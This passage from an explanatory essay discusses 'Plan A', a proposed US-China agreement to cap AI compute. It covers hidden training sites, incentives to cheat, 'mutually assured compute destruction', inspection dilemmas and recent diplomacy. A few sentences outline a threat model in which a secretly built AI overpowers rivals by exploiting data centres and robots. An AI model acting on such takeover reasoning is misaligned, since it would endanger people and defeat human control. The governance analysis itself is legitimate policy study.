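| What holds back a hidden project | Rivals have vastly more chips | It has few new ideas to copy |
| Main danger | The deal breaks down when everyone has far more chips | A hidden project outgrows everything legal |

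A hidden site of a given size matters more under an agreement that caps AI computing. The 500,000 hidden H100-equivalents would shrink from 0.25% of the world's computing to 0.0025% if the total grew a hundredfold after 2029. Their share would stay at 0.25% if the total were frozen, and would rise to almost 2.5% if governments destroyed nine-tenths of the declared chips. Under MIRI's treaty, a site with only 100,000 H100-equivalents could repeat the Grok 4 training run, which would be 500 times larger than any legal run.

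The hidden project might learn faster under Plan A than under a cap, because it could read everyone else's research. But under Plan A its rivals could defend themselves with huge numbers of AI systems as good as top human experts, whereas under a cap they would have little beyond today's models.

In a reply to a commenter on *AI 2040*, AI Futures Project argues against a more drastic plan to dismantle the chip industry because it might make a secret project more valuable. A secret project with 100,000 chips would bring little strategic advantage under Plan A, but might bring a good deal in a world that had given up advanced computing. After ten years of improved algorithms, that project could be a few years from automating AI research while everyone else was still negotiating.

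The commenter has several good answers. Countries that had destroyed their own chip factories would take a violation very seriously, and the commenter thinks spies would have a more than 70% chance of discovering one. A secret AI would also need factories and robots before it could overpower anyone, and these would stand out in a world without advanced computing. But in Plan A, a secretly built AI that was smarter than its rivals could exploit existing data centres and robots.

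The commenter also believes most chips fail after about five years of use. If so, a hidden project that couldn't replace its chips would run out of them long before a fourteen-year effort finished, under either design.

The cap on compute would be easier to enforce than rules on training methods. Inspectors can count chips and the machines that make them, but regulators would have to judge whether a new training method made a model smarter or merely more pleasant to use. The commenter doubts that regulating training methods could slow progress more than twofold. AI Futures Project partly agrees. It thinks a version of Plan A that relies mainly on limiting compute would be easier to enforce, and it wants to see one.

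Its own version would work best if most new algorithms helped only large projects. Gundlach and colleagues found that most past gains were of this kind, which is encouraging, but the finding is uncertain. A single discovery that worked well on modest hardware could defeat either agreement. Keeping that discovery secret would stop private groups from using it. But another participant in the discussion points out that the American and Chinese governments would presumably both know of it, and each could run it without telling the other.

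### Signing in order to slow the rival down

A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objects that China would gain from signing and cheating even if its secret project failed, because the agreement would slow the United States. On this view, a 10% chance of the project succeeding would be an added benefit.

This is a good reason not to treat a signature as evidence of good faith, but a weaker reason to expect China to cheat, because China would get the slowdown by signing and complying. Cheating would add a small chance of winning the race and a larger chance of losing the agreement. If China expects to lose an unrestricted race, as AI Futures Project believes it should, preserving the agreement would matter most to it.

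China would have more reason to cheat if it came to think the deal would soon end anyway. A secret project would prepare it for that, and it would have little to lose by getting caught. Alexander notes that the main US–Russian nuclear treaties lasted for decades but expired in 2026, and that the nuclear deal with Iran lasted only briefly. This is one reason he wants Plan A to achieve its aims within a decade or two. The other is that better chips and algorithms will eventually let people train dangerous models on equipment that nobody can track.

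### Stored chips and a sudden race

Letting declared compute grow makes hidden projects less important but makes a breakdown of the agreement more dangerous. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates that the world would have about 100 times as much compute by 2033 as when the pause began, and 10,000 times as much by 2040. If each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion five times faster, it would run 25 times faster in 2033 and about 600 times faster in 2040. A process that would have taken a year when the pause began would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

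With the AI Futures Project's current best guess of sixfold, the speed-up in 2040 would be about 1,300 times. At the low end of the project's range, it would be 150 times, and the year would shrink to two or three days. These figures extrapolate far from a rough relationship, but even at the lowest, governments would have almost no time to react.

AI Futures Project proposes mutually assured compute destruction. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), the group's Daniel Kokotajlo says that if the deal broke down, the data centres built since it began should be destroyed, returning everyone to roughly where they started. Each country would put its new data centres where the other could attack them. The United States might build in Mongolia, for example, within range of China.

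This plan relies on the same vulnerability as MAIM, but for a narrower purpose. Each government would know in advance which buildings it could destroy and what event would justify doing so. It would still have to act within days, perhaps while its rival insisted that nothing had happened. The attacks would also miss any hidden site. A hidden project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would be small compared with the 200 million of 2029, but if the attacks also destroyed most of the older data centres, it could become one of the largest left.

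Kokotajlo's group estimates how much computing China could hide without leaving unambiguous evidence, but says less about what should happen when the evidence is ambiguous. According to a LessWrong critique of *AI 2040*, the plan explains in detail how to make computing visible but contains no procedure for making decisions. In a reply under the critique, the group defends leaving governments to settle cases as they arise, and invites better proposals. That may be realistic, but the two sides would most need an agreed procedure when a report of a secret site is only partly convincing. Without one, each would again have to decide alone whether to attack or wait.

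### What inspectors would learn

Inspections can make a country less safe even if it isn't cheating. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that monitoring has to reveal enough to expose cheating but not so much that it endangers the inspected country. If no level of monitoring does both, both sides keep arming, even though a deal would cost them less. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq after the 1991 war, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

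The problem looks manageable for large declared data centres. Satellites already show where they are, so inspections would reveal little about location. Plan A also requires companies to publish their methods, which leaves inspectors fewer secrets to steal, though they might still learn how to gain access to the model weights. Equipment that confirms what a chip is doing without revealing the data could reduce that risk.

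Searching for undeclared sites is harder. To show that it has no secret project, a country might have to open military bases, intelligence facilities and underground sites that have nothing to do with AI. A full register of chips would also reveal to its rival small facilities that satellites can't identify. Governments therefore have the strongest reasons to refuse the inspections that would do most to rule out a hidden site. A rival couldn't tell from a refusal whether the country was guarding an AI project or its missiles.

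Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that no verification system removes the need for trust. Each country would still have to trust the original chip count, the monitoring devices, the inspectors and the people who settle disputes. Monitoring can detect violations, but it can't give either country a reason to keep to the deal as technology and the balance of power change.

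AI Futures Project hopes that AI will eventually make it easier to verify that neither side is training in secret. By 2040 in its scenario, reliable lie detectors and audits that protect confidential data have convinced both countries that no hidden project exists. The group thinks a hidden project would very likely be discovered even without these tools, though it is less sure of this. An agreement signed in the next few years would have to hold at first without them.

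### Spending a lead on a pause

A country that is ahead can slow down alone, but only until its rival catches up. With a seven-month lead, it can stop completely for seven months or work at half speed for fourteen. This assumes the rival keeps its pace, but Kokotajlo thinks China would slow down too, because so much of its progress builds on American work. He now favours regulating American companies first and then inviting China to match the rules.

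IFP, an American think tank, would rather extend the US lead. It recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and action against distillation, to give the United States more time and leverage to manage the risks of automated research. It also wants intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor foreign computing without the other country's help. That monitoring would be useful with or without an agreement, and a government that trusted its own intelligence could accept less intrusive inspections.

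Plan A uses up more of the lead. It lets other countries catch up to a shared limit, so the United States would no longer be ahead if the deal collapsed. When a reader asked whether the pause would use up the whole lead, AI Futures Project said no, because by 2040 in its scenario it is very confident that no hidden project exists. If the deal collapsed in 2033, it would be too early for that confidence. The same reader worries that dozens of laboratories might then be able to build superintelligence, instead of only one or two. Another reader describes Plan A as a way to gain several years of safety research while expecting China to cheat a little and eventually leave.

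### Where laboratories and governments stand

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has called for an "extra year or two" to deal with the risks. An American lead of about seven months is too short to provide that time by itself. The 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes to secure through export controls would be just long enough, with no margin. Amodei's September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposes outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic has committed to the outside evaluators whatever its competitors do.

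The American and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange is due by November.

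An incident channel could help the two governments check a frightening report before acting on it. It would not require either government to count its chips or admit inspectors, and both steps get harder as more chips go untracked. In their summary of Kokotajlo's interview, Rodriguez and Cox report the group's estimate that something like Plan A has a 5% to 20% chance of happening.
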